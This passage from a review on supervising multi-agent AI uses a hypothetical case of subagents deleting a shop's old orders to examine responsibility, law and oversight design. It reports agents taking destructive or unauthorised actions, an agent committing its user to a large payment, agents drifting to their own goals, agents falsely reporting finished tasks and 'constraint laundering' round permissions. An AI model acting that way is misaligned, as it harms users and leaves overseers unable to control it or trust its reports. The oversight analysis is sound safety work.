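In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts conventional programs, which follow instructions written in advance, with agents, which work out their actions as they go. According to Foster, oversight therefore changes from giving commands to deciding where to direct attention. Since Dana can't look at all 240 things, the useful question may be which three or four deserve her time.

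The answer depends on which decisions Dana meant to keep for herself. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that users tend to specify the result they want much more clearly than who may decide what along the way. Someone might be happy for an agent to gather information but expect to make the important choices herself. Asking her about everything is a burden, and asking her only about the important choices fails if she lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. Even if Dana is an excellent engineer, she could lack the context and time to judge a request at three in the morning to approve a deletion.

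Mirsky and colleagues list supervisors, operators, peers and bystanders among the roles people can have around agents. They say that a person's role helps determine what she can observe and whether she is a party to the interaction at all. What she can observe also seems to help determine her role. If a system shows Dana only a final summary, she can't respond to the work as it happens, so the stricter version of the participant view would not count her as a participant even if she wanted to be one.

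### What people do when they can choose

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that people on free and paid consumer plans had with Claude on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for agents, so it shows how people divide work with a chatbot in practice, not how they supervise subagents.

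To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a language model label the conversations instead of reading them themselves. One label placed each conversation on a scale from the AI acting alone to the human having complete control. The model classified 72 per cent as led by the human with help from the AI, and 18.2 per cent as done by the AI with little or no human input. It classified the rest as either roughly equal partnerships or almost entirely under human control.

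People handed over some kinds of work much more fully than others:

| Task | Share in which the AI worked with little or no human input |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting documents between formats | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Moving records between databases seems more like converting a document than getting medical advice, which may be one reason it feels natural to hand over the whole task. But Dana's job put the original records at risk, whereas a bad document conversion usually leaves the original intact.

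In 41 per cent of conversations, people asked for the entire result at once, which received the lowest score for breaking up the work. Shao and colleagues think this shows that people mostly have autonomous delegation in mind, yet they also found that people led most conversations. These findings are compatible if people typically ask for everything in their first message and then take charge by reacting to what they get. Dana's one-line instruction would be quite ordinary as an opening message, but she was unusual in sending nothing more until morning.

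People reacted more when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial, reversible tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of people who used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent. But they did not keep dividing the work into smaller pieces as the stakes rose. They also reworked the output less often on high-stakes tasks (52 per cent) than on tasks one level below (60 per cent), and more of them simply tried to understand it. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most, although someone who tries to understand a legal document before relying on it may be overseeing it quite well.

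Nearly half of all conversations ran into trouble, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. People tried to fix the problem in 78.7 per cent of those conversations, most often by directly correcting a misunderstanding. When they challenged the AI's reasoning, the trouble led to something useful 81.5 per cent of the time. These efforts are signs, at least on the human side, of the responsiveness that Bratman looks for between people who act together.

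We should be careful about applying the figures to subagents. A chatbot normally stops after each reply until the person writes back, which gives her a chance to lead at every turn. An orchestrator can keep working whether or not she is there. The 72 per cent may therefore result as much from how chat works as from what people prefer. The labels are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests, because the researchers refined each one by comparing the model's answers with human judgements on only ten conversations.

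The study also can't show how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. Correcting a chatbot's answer differs from refusing a command before it runs. To measure approvals and refusals, a developer would need to record how often agents asked for permission, what people answered and how quickly. Speed matters because someone who approves 50 requests after two seconds each is probably not reading them.

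Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, analysed 2,733 posts and comments from two Reddit communities in January and early February 2026. In the community for people who run OpenClaw agents, those who discussed human control were mostly concerned with permissions, limits on what agents could run, and ways to undo mistakes. In the other, about a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch, people were more concerned with whether they could trust the agents and who was responsible for what the agents wrote.

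The study covers only what early enthusiasts said in the first days of both communities, not what they did. Still, the OpenClaw users' idea of control suits large numbers of subagents better than reviewing every action does. A supervisor can set permissions and make a backup before going to bed, and both measures work as well for 120 subagents as for six. But neither requires her to follow what the agents are doing, so she could have good control of the work in this sense without taking part in it.

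## Who answers for what the subagents do

Dana can set permissions and go to bed without knowing that an agent is deleting orders the shop needs. On discovering the loss, the shop's owner may want an explanation, someone to blame, or money to rebuild the records. The owner may have to turn to a different person for each. An insurer pays for losses it did not cause, and a careful engineer might owe an explanation for a loss nobody could fairly blame her for. So what the owner wants may determine whether it matters that Dana acted with the agents, used them, or planned their work from outside.

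### The argument that nobody is responsible

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should be responsible for a harm but no one fittingly can be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create such gaps. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible because she can predict and control its behavior, and its manufacturer for similar reasons. But a learning machine can change the rules it acts on during use, so neither may be able to predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.

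In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose such a weapon decides to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. The weapon chose that target, not its programmers or the officer who sent it, but punishing it would make no sense because it cannot suffer.

Dana's orchestrator gives other agents instructions that neither she nor its developer has seen, though it probably does not retrain itself overnight. If responsibility for the deletion required control over that particular act, neither of them would seem responsible.

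Nyholm thinks that unpredictability and a lack of direct control do not create a responsibility gap as long as people set a machine's goals and can stop or update it. He would accept that a gap existed if a robot appeared from nowhere and joined a battle, and he allows that one could arise if people lost control of their machines. Since Dana started the agents and could have stopped them, he would look for the responsible person among the humans involved.

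### When the answers point to different people

Nyholm suggests questions for finding that person. He wrote them for automated cars, but we can adapt them to Dana's night:

| Question | Answer for the night of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Who is supervising the system? | Dana |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | Dana, if she is awake; the developer could also shut down its service |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | Dana's instruction and the developer's default settings |
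| Who is best placed to observe it? | Dana, who could read the transcripts but was asleep |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | Mostly the developer |

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter. He admits it is hard to decide who is most responsible when a car's owner chooses the destination and its maker determines how it gets there, and he does not try to settle the question.

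Roos de Jong, in a reply to Nyholm, argues that such cases do leave a responsibility gap. The owner and the car company each collaborate with the car, but not with each other. They are not on the same team or in one chain of command, and their interests may conflict. We could identify everyone involved and still not know how to divide responsibility among them. The problem gets worse if several groups wrote the software.

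De Jong also draws on the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves the punishment. If each person gets a small share of the blame, the shares may not add up to what people think the harm calls for.

De Jong is right that Nyholm's questions don't provide a way to divide responsibility. But lacking a rule for dividing responsibility among several responsible people is different from having nobody who could fittingly be responsible, which is what Matthias feared. The retribution gap may be harder to close, though a strong wish to blame someone is not evidence that anyone deserves blame.

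Her objection also applies beyond Nyholm's theory. The participant, instrument and outside-planner views all describe Dana's relationship to the agents but not her relationship to the developer, which a dispute over the lost records would probably depend on.

### Owing an explanation without being at fault

If Dana had taken proper care and a rare fault still destroyed the orders, Köhler would call the loss an accident, and blaming her would be unfair. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks someone in her position must still answer for the harm, and calls this strict moral answerability. He, Kevin Baum and two colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

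To be answerable, in their sense, is to owe others an explanation and a justification. Dana could justify what happened by showing the owner that she had taken a reasonable risk. She could offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have protected the orders but explaining why she could not have known this. She could also deny that the agents caused the loss, or argue that her role did not require her to guard against it. If none of these replies was true, she could at least acknowledge the harm and apologise. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

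She answers to the people whose interests her role required her to protect, such as the owner and perhaps the accountant. They can demand an answer even though she can't reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If Dana could not have foreseen the deletion, she had no such opportunity. Kiener accepts the principle but says that the opportunity can come earlier. Dana could not respond to the danger at three in the morning, but the evening before, she could respond to the fact that losing data is bad by taking precautions against it. Answerability is "strict" because, like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on fault.

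This reply is convincing as long as the earlier opportunity was real. If Dana's employer had required her to use a system with no permission settings, she would have had less opportunity to take precautions, and the employer more. Baum and colleagues also say that the provider must answer for a system that fails to follow a supervisor's reasonable terms.

Their account doesn't cover cases with several agents. Dana's precautions might not reach a subagent if the orchestrator left them out of its brief, but she could guard against that risk too.

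Dana's role involved protecting the records, and she had a chance to protect them. Both are true on all three views, so this argument doesn't require her to have acted with the agents.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns of the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. She calls this a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, it protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

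One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Many people blamed the operators, although the control room's design had misled them. Dana is in a similar position if an orchestrator tells her that the orders table has moved successfully but leaves out the deletions.

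Asking Dana to approve more of the agents' actions could make this worse. If she missed one harmful command, the record would show that she had approved it, but it would be less obvious that she had only seconds to decide.

Defenders of strict answerability can reply that they are asking Dana for an explanation and not yet blaming her. But people who are angry about a loss may not respect that distinction, and the first person who has to explain is easy to blame. Given Elish's warning, we should judge Dana's answer by what she could realistically have noticed or prevented, which is often much less than her formal powers suggest.

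### How the law sorts these relationships

Courts faced versions of these problems long before AI. In American law, a person's liability for harm depends on her relationship to whoever or whatever caused it, though the details vary between states.

People who act together can be liable for one another's wrongs. According to Yao, the American rule covers anyone who acts under a common design with a wrongdoer or knowingly gives him substantial help. If two drivers race on a public road and one hits a cyclist, the cyclist may be able to sue both. But an orchestrator has no legal duties to breach, so this rule would not make Dana and the orchestrator joint wrongdoers, even if they moved the records together.

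Criminal law also covers people who act through an innocent agent. If a man gives a nurse a poisoned syringe and tells her it is medicine, the law treats him as the killer. Köhler says much the same about Nyholm's bank robbery example, where he sees the adult as using the child as an instrument. The idea fits someone who deliberately has an AI agent commit fraud, but not Dana, who never meant to lose the orders.

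An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer normally remains liable during what courts call a detour, such as a delivery driver's short stop for coffee, but not during a frolic, such as driving to another town to see a friend. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. The usual test for whether a worker is an employee or a contractor is whether the person hiring controls how the work gets done or only what the result should be.

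The user of a product answers for using it carelessly, while its maker may have to answer for defects and missing warnings. American agency law seems to treat AI agents as products. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, an influential restatement of that law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The user therefore can't claim that it went on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from the job for personal reasons. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answers.

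The legal rule is consistent with the instrument view but isn't strong evidence for it. Nobody can sue a program or collect money from it, so courts would have reason to look for a human or company behind it even if the program could share an intention.

### Tools, joint plans and drift

Yao thinks the law should treat some AI agents as more than tools, because a user may choose the goal and leave every other decision to the agent. He proposes sorting cases by who did the planning:

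| Type of interaction | Who plans | Closest legal comparison | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user controls each step | Use of a product | The user for misuse, the maker for defects |
| Collaborative planning | Usually, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer for risky means, unless the user controlled or approved them |
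| Autonomous drift | The agent substitutes a goal of its own | An employee's frolic | The developer |

In collaborative planning, a human can also carry out an AI system's advice. Yao's example is a pair of lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He compares them to professionals who rely on a consultant and have a duty to question what the consultant tells them. Dana would have a similar duty if she used the orchestrator's report to assure the owner that every record was safe.

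His main example of a user setting the goal is an agent that agreed to pay for a sponsorship in Davos, a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. The user, Sebastian Heyneman, had asked only for a speaking slot or some meetings. The agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to paying 24,000 francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

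Yao would have a court examine the record of the agent's work and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
3. Did the agent have permission to take the step?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or legally binding, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

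The sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman into Davos, so Yao counts it as collaborative planning even though Heyneman had not authorised it. He thinks a request for meetings should not authorise a payment of that size. The developer might be liable if the agent could make financial commitments without a spending cap or having to ask for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts, he would be partly at fault.

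This would settle whether the user or the developer bears the loss, but the organisers might still be able to hold the user to the deal. Dickinson Wright notes that nearly every American state has adopted a law under which software can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. An American user in a similar position might have to pay the organisers, then try to recover the money from the developer.

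A subagent that deleted old orders so that there would be less to move would resemble the Davos agent under Yao's questions, because it would have chosen a harmful means to Dana's goal. If it had deleted them to make room for a project unrelated to the move, that would be drift, and Yao would say that Dana was no longer liable for its conduct.

The line between these cases is less clear than the four questions make it seem. Yao's general description of drift includes agents that take unapproved actions without checking with the user, as the Davos agent did. Only his second question, about the connection to the user's goal, keeps the sponsorship out of that category. But an agent could describe almost anything it did as a step towards the goal, so a court could not simply accept its account.

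The comparison with contractors also has the awkward consequence that Dana might reduce her liability by typing one line and asking no questions, since someone who hires a contractor is usually safer the less she interferes. Yao limits this by counting it against a user if she knowingly gives an agent broad authority. That seems right, but it makes Dana's share of the responsibility depend on how careful she was as well as on who planned the work.

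### California's rule against blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

An independent event can sometimes break the legal link between a person's carelessness and a later harm. An analysis for the California Legislature warned that defendants might say an AI system's decisions had broken that link, and the legislature wanted to block that argument.

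AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that the law covers everyone from the company that built the model to the business that uses it, even if that business could see little of how it worked. Elish's concern applies in practice here because the business may be the easiest party to sue.

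If Dana were sued in California, she could not defend herself by saying that the subagent decided on its own to delete the orders. She could argue that nobody in her position would have foreseen the deletion, or that the developer should have made the system ask first. But "I could not have foreseen it" may rest on the same facts as "the AI did it by itself". In *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users foresee, and that courts may struggle with this. A defendant could therefore raise Matthias's argument again as a dispute about foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves open.

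The law is also hard to reconcile with Yao's treatment of drift. A user who said only that her agent had drifted would come close to making the argument the law forbids. She would do better to say that the developer had sold her a system that could change its goal without notifying her.

A nonprofit's current lawsuit against OpenAI, brought under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, raises the same issue. Dickinson Wright reports that the nonprofit argues the company can't escape the consequences of unsafe actions by saying an AI took them. The defence Dickinson Wright describes relies on OpenAI's precautions, such as holding back a model that did not meet its safety standards, rather than on its agents' autonomy. AB 316 does not rule out that kind of defence.

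A US Senate bill announced in October 2026 would create separate liability tests for those who run agents and those who build them. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says that developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill probably would not cover Dana's loss, because it concerns hacking and her agents had permission to use the shop's database.

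### Finding the subagent that caused the loss

Knowing which agent went wrong can help show which human should answer for it. If Dana never mentioned the accountant, the omission was hers. If she did, but the orchestrator left it out of the brief or a subagent ignored it, the developer has more to explain. But the harm may not have come from any single agent.

One of the two subagents archived the 2019 orders and the other deleted archived records. Each step was harmless separately, but together they caused the loss. An investigator could use leave-one-out, which changes or removes one agent, keeps the others and compares the results. If a loss counts as 1 and no loss as 0, each subagent scores 1, because removing either would save the orders. Each therefore seems to have caused the whole loss. But if each subagent would have deleted the orders without the other, removing one would change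 nothing, so each would score 0 even though together they destroyed the records.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's effect over different combinations of the other agents. With two subagents, A and B, it is:

A's score = ½ × (loss with A alone − loss with neither) + ½ × (loss with both − loss with B alone)

In the archiving case, A scores ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. In the other case, it also scores ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The scores now add up to the whole loss. But they would be the same whether the archiving agent had followed a sensible instruction or ignored one, so they don't show who was at fault.

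In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that which agent seems most important also depends on how an investigator tests it. They studied teams of agents on several kinds of task, including Minecraft planning tasks that used five specialised agents and, in some designs, an orchestrator. When they removed agents, importance was concentrated in roles the system could not run without, such as the orchestrator. When they gave agents a different model instead, importance was spread much more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally, the team that worked only through an orchestrator scored 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when their models were changed.

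A method that takes less compute is to have a language model read the record and predict what would have happened without a given agent. On the planning tasks, 30 to 52 per cent of these predictions did not match what happened when the researchers removed the agent. Most of the errors were cases where the model predicted success but the team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5 mini. If the shop's owner asked an AI system to read the transcripts and say whether the orders would have survived without a certain subagent, the answer would be weak evidence.

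Lu and colleagues measured how much agents contribute across many tasks rather than investigating a single accident. Dana could try rerunning her job on a backup with one agent changed, but the other agents might not make the same choices again. Lu and colleagues also found, when they tested a medical system, that the agents that made its diagnoses more accurate sometimes made its behaviour less ethical, so the subagent that contributed most to losing the records may not be the one that did most of the moving.

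Incomplete evidence also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that splitting a decision among agents scatters the evidence of how it was made and obscures who was responsible. He bases this on an analysis of system designs and does not test it on real investigations. An investigator with full transcripts might still trace a deletion quite easily, especially if one agent ran one obviously harmful command.

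### The deleted records on each view

Suppose Dana told the orchestrator to clear out old records before the move and mentioned that the accountant needed the 2019 orders. She let the agents delete records without asking and made no backup. The orchestrator left the remark out of its brief to the subagents, and one of them deleted the orders.

On the participant view, clearing out old records was part of what Dana and the agents did together, so she answers for the deletion as one of those who did it. When people act together, each can often point to the others' share of the blame. The agents can't bear any blame, so acting with them doesn't reduce Dana's responsibility.

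On the instrument view, the loss resulted from how Dana used a risky tool. Under Köhler's norms for users and suppliers, she should have kept a copy or limited what the agents could delete, and the developer should have made the system safe enough to use and warned her of its limits.

On the outside-planner view, Dana answers mainly for the plan. She chose the goal, granted the permission and left out the backup. But the orchestrator wrote the brief that omitted the accountant, and it cannot answer for that. We would have to ask why the developer built it to pass on so little and why Dana relied on it for a job that could destroy data. This view emphasizes the developer's choices more than the other views do, at least when the orchestrator did most of the planning.

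On all three views, Dana is accountable for allowing deletions without a backup, and the developer is not excused. The views differ more if the subagent was never asked to clear anything out and deleted the orders on its own initiative. A defender of the participant view can then say that the deletion was not part of the joint activity, and a defender of the outside-planner view that it was not part of the plan. On both views, Dana would still answer for failing to prevent it. On the instrument view, it matters less whether the deletion belonged to the task, because someone who releases a dangerous dog is responsible for more than what she told it to bite. Even in this case, all three views would probably lead to the same judgment about blame. Dana is at fault if she could easily have prevented the deletion, but not if she took every reasonable precaution.

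The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what it did and could have done. The Brighter Side News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes the communication scholar Martin Hilbert's proposal to trace the human choices behind a harm through five stages: choosing the system's objective, training it, deploying it, instructing it and looking after it once it is in use. Dana gave the instructions and made some deployment decisions, such as the permissions. The developer trained the system, or chose a model someone else had trained, and decided what the orchestrator would pass on and when the system would ask for confirmation.

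Baum and colleagues say that one person's responsibility does not shrink when someone else is responsible too. Dana and the developer could both owe the owner a full explanation. Compensation, however, is often divided. If the loss were $50,000 and a court assigned 30 per cent of the fault to Dana and 70 per cent to the developer, they might have to pay $15,000 and $35,000 respectively. In some places the owner could instead collect the full amount from either of them and leave the two to divide it between themselves.

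Contracts can change who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. Such a term might stop Dana's firm from recovering its losses from the provider, but it would not normally bind people who never agreed to it, such as the shop's customers.

A developer also cannot always escape responsibility by saying that people should have checked. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the information, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google was publishing to the public, whereas Dana's system reported to one engineer who had agreed to use it, so a court might expect more checking from her. She could have read the transcripts in the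 morning, but by then the orders were gone. The developer would still have to explain why the summary had not mentioned them.

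## How to arrange human oversight of many agents

Dana had her best chance to save the shop's orders before she went to bed, when she could have made a backup, forbidden deletions, or told the orchestrator when to wake her. Which precaution she should put first depends partly on whether she supervises as a participant in the agents' work or as an external controller.

### What each view recommends

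If Dana is a participant, she and the orchestrator need a plan that both can see and ask each other about. The orchestrator would show her how it planned to divide the job and what it understood the job's purpose to be. Dana would tell it what she would do herself and when it could reach her. During the night it might ask whether anyone still used the 2019 orders, and she might ask why it planned to clear anything out. They would need a way to exchange questions like these as well as permission requests.

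If the agents are instruments, the supervisor should prepare as Köhler's dog handler does, by finding out how often they fail at this kind of job, limiting the damage they can do, and making sure she has a working stop control. It matters less whether the agents understand why her orders are important, as long as they can't delete those orders.

If Dana is an outside planner, she should put most of her effort into the plan. Like Baker, her agents may not step in when a task goes undone, so the plan has to cover the order of the tasks, what happens if one fails, and who settles conflicts. She would also want to read the orchestrator's briefs to check that the plan reaches the subagents.

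A careful supervisor could take some of each of these precautions, but they compete for her time. If Dana spends an hour explaining the shop's needs to the orchestrator, she can't use that hour to test it on a copy of the database. When a mistake could destroy data, there is a good argument for starting with limits, because they work even if she is wrong about what the agents are. She may lose the orders if she treats a tool as a partner and relies on it to notice problems it can't, whereas treating a capable partner as a tool only loses her some of its help. But she can only set limits against harms she has thought of, and an agent that understood the purpose of the job might ask about one she had missed.

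### Sheridan's five functions

Engineers met a similar problem when people stopped operating machines directly and began supervising automated ones. Thomas Sheridan, who studied remotely operated undersea machines at MIT, called this supervisory control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* sets out the five functions he gave the supervisor:

1. Plan what task the machine should do, and how, before it starts.
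2. Teach the computer the plan, which for an AI agent means configuring and instructing it.
3. Monitor the work to detect faults.
4. Intervene when something goes wrong.
5. Learn from the result what to do differently next time.

On the night of the deletion, Dana did a little planning and teaching but didn't monitor or intervene, and she learned a great deal the next morning.

Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring is the weakest of the five for AI agents. People are bad at monitoring for long periods because their attention drifts and they get used to warning signs. Dana also has limited time for each agent and each action, and the more closely she watches, the less she gains by delegating. Baum and colleagues conclude that a supervisor should put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand, and into learning afterwards.

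This advice is awkward for the participant view, because a supervisor can plan, teach and learn without doing anything while the agents work, and so may end up outside the activity. To remain a participant on the stricter version of that view, she would have to keep responding to the work in some way, for example by answering the agents' questions.

In economists' theory of delegation, the worker has interests of her own, and the employer has to use incentives to align them with his. Baum and colleagues think the danger with AI agents is instead that training has left the agent with tendencies that don't match what its supervisor wants, or that its behaviour drifts as it works. Paying a subagent by results would achieve nothing, but the theory's other tools, such as limits on what the agent may do and reports that reveal when it has strayed, transfer well.

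### Meaningful human control

Planning well doesn't guarantee that the agents' behaviour depends on the plan in the right way. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of an autonomous system:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.
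- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

The accountant's need for the 2019 orders was a reason to keep them. We can check whether Dana's system tracked this reason by asking what it would have done if the accountant hadn't needed them. If it would have deleted them either way, it wasn't tracking the reason. A system also wouldn't be tracking the reason if the orders survived only because the delete command happened to fail.

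Tracing is hard to satisfy when several companies and agents are involved, because it calls for one person with enough understanding to be responsible. The developer knows that an orchestrator can leave things out of a brief but knows nothing about the accountant, while Dana knows about the accountant but may not know how briefs work. Their combined knowledge may not satisfy the condition. Dana could close the gap by reading the documentation or testing the system first.

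The two conditions don't specify which reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, from distal reasons, such as longer-term plans and values. A self-driving car might brake for every pedestrian and give way at every junction, but otherwise drive as fast as it can even though its owner planned to get home safely rather than quickly. The car would be tracking the proximal reasons but not its owner's distal one. Subagents can fail in the same way when every command makes sense for its own task but their work as a whole defeats the purpose of the job.

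Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the system should track reasons that count for or against an action, not merely whatever moves the supervisor. If Dana is tired and wants the job over with, a system that skipped its checks to please her would be following her wishes, but her job gives her a strong reason to want the checks. Veluwenkamp notes, however, that if a reason counts for everyone, a system that tracks it might be under anyone's control or no one's. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make certain reasons theirs. Everybody has some reason not to destroy useful records, but Dana has a particular duty to protect the shop's. They admit that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

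None of this requires Dana and the agents to share an intention. A good tool could track her reasons, and so could agents following a plan she made from outside the activity. A designer can therefore use the conditions without deciding which view is right.

### Setting the terms in advance

Reactive oversight means watching an agent's actions and stepping in during or after them. Baum and colleagues illustrate the limits of this approach with an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full slot. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the declined meetings are with students she is supposed to supervise. She could approve each refusal individually without seeing the pattern. If she looked only at the week's totals, she would see it after the students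 had missed their meetings.

Baum and colleagues therefore want supervisors to add anticipatory oversight, which means setting, before the agent acts, the rules, limits and values under which it works. They call the result a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content. Dana's might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | What Dana might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Move the shop's records by morning, but put completeness before the deadline |
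| Authorisation boundaries | Read and copy anything in the old database, and change nothing in it |
| Considerations | The accountant and some customers rely on old orders, so an order's age doesn't make it useless |
| Escalation triggers | Stop and ask before any deletion, or if more than 1 per cent of a table's rows fail a check |

The escalation triggers restore reactive oversight, on terms Dana chose in advance. The considerations are needed because no list of rules covers every case. For example, a rule to leave out records more than five years old might have an exception for tax records, and that exception might not apply if the accountant already has copies. An agent that knows the reasons for a rule has some chance of handling a case its supervisor did not anticipate.

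Dana may not be able to rely much on the considerations. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and colleagues, which found that language models did well on neatly presented moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from a lot of irrelevant material. A database full of old orders is mostly irrelevant material, so Dana would be unwise to rely on a subagent's judgement for anything she could secure with a boundary.

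Once the agenda is written, developers need a way to make the agents follow it. They can train an agent to respond to such instructions, build checks into its decision-making, or restrict it from outside, for example by running it where it can't reach the original records. Baum and colleagues expect a good system to combine all three.

After each run, the supervisor checks what the agents did against the agenda and revises the agenda. The researcher might notice the pattern of refusals and add that meetings with her students take priority over interviews with journalists. She may not have known she held this view until she saw the agent act against it. This cycle suits the secretary, which makes many small, fixable mistakes, but not Dana's job, because she moves the database once and may find out what her agenda lacked only when the orders are gone. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out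 a draft agenda in simulations or isolated test runs. When a job happens only once and can't be undone, the supervisor has to learn from a test on a copy instead.

### Four ways to fail, and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues identify four kinds of failure, each of which points to someone who should answer for it:

| Failure | Example from Dana's night | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Dana never mentions that the accountant needs the orders | Dana |
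| Translation | She mentions it, but the system doesn't turn it into anything the subagents can use | The provider |
| Compliance | A subagent receives the rule and deletes the orders anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | No one compares the logs with the agenda, or the logs are too poor for anyone to do so | Dana if she was careless, the provider if the logs were inadequate |

They find the evidence on compliance most worrying. In tests of working AI agents, Shapira and colleagues recorded eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. False reports like these also make inspection harder, because a supervisor who reads only the agents' reports will find nothing wrong.

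Baum and colleagues say the technology must let a supervisor express the agenda as reasons, let her check the agents' behaviour against it, and put her revisions into effect quickly and reliably. They doubt that current systems fully meet these requirements. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk uses, people should postpone those uses until the technology is ready. That seems too strict for Dana's job if she has a tested backup, since the worst outcome would be a wasted night. The conclusion is more persuasive for an agent that rejects people's applications for benefits.

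Critics could object that all this paperwork creates an illusion of control. A company might have a long agenda that has no effect on its agents, and hold monthly inspections that nobody takes seriously. Baum and colleagues accept this danger but reply that their approach at least makes the pretence easier to identify. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a checklist, as is looking for patterns across many actions from filing records of them. The supervisor also remains answerable for harm within her role, however good her paperwork is.

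They acknowledge the limits of their reply, but someone still has to look for a pretence to identify it. The tracking condition suggests a more direct test, and an auditor would learn more from one such test than from a year of signed inspection forms. Dana could change one line of her agenda, run the job again on a copy and see whether the agents behave differently. If she replaces "keep all orders" with "leave out orders from before 2020" and the agents do exactly what they did before, the agenda isn't controlling them.

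Baum and colleagues' account covers a single supervisor who oversees one or more agents in a clear setting. They say it needs further work before it covers agents that negotiate jointly, several supervisors sharing oversight, or an institution as supervisor. The method of supervision could accommodate more people, but their analysis of responsibility does not yet cover them. If two of Dana's subagents agreed between themselves which orders to archive and which to delete, she could not use the table of failures to determine who should answer for the result.

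### Permissions that narrow and records that last

A boundary that Dana sets for the orchestrator is of little use if a subagent can ignore it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes that an agent's authority should only ever shrink as work passes from one agent to another. An agent may do something only if everyone above it in the chain may do it too:

permissions of the last agent = Dana's ∩ the orchestrator's ∩ the subagent's

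The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". Suppose Dana may read, copy, delete and spend money, the orchestrator may read, copy and delete, and a subagent may read and copy. All three have only reading and copying in common, so that is all the subagent can do. If the subagent starts another agent that still has a password from an earlier job for deleting records, the new agent can't use that password, because nobody can pass on a permission they don't have.

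For this to work, the database has to check the authority of the whole chain, not just whether the agent at the end has a valid password. Besanson also wants each agent's restrictions to pass to any agent it calls. Otherwise an agent that isn't allowed to do something could get a less restricted agent to do it, which he calls "constraint laundering".

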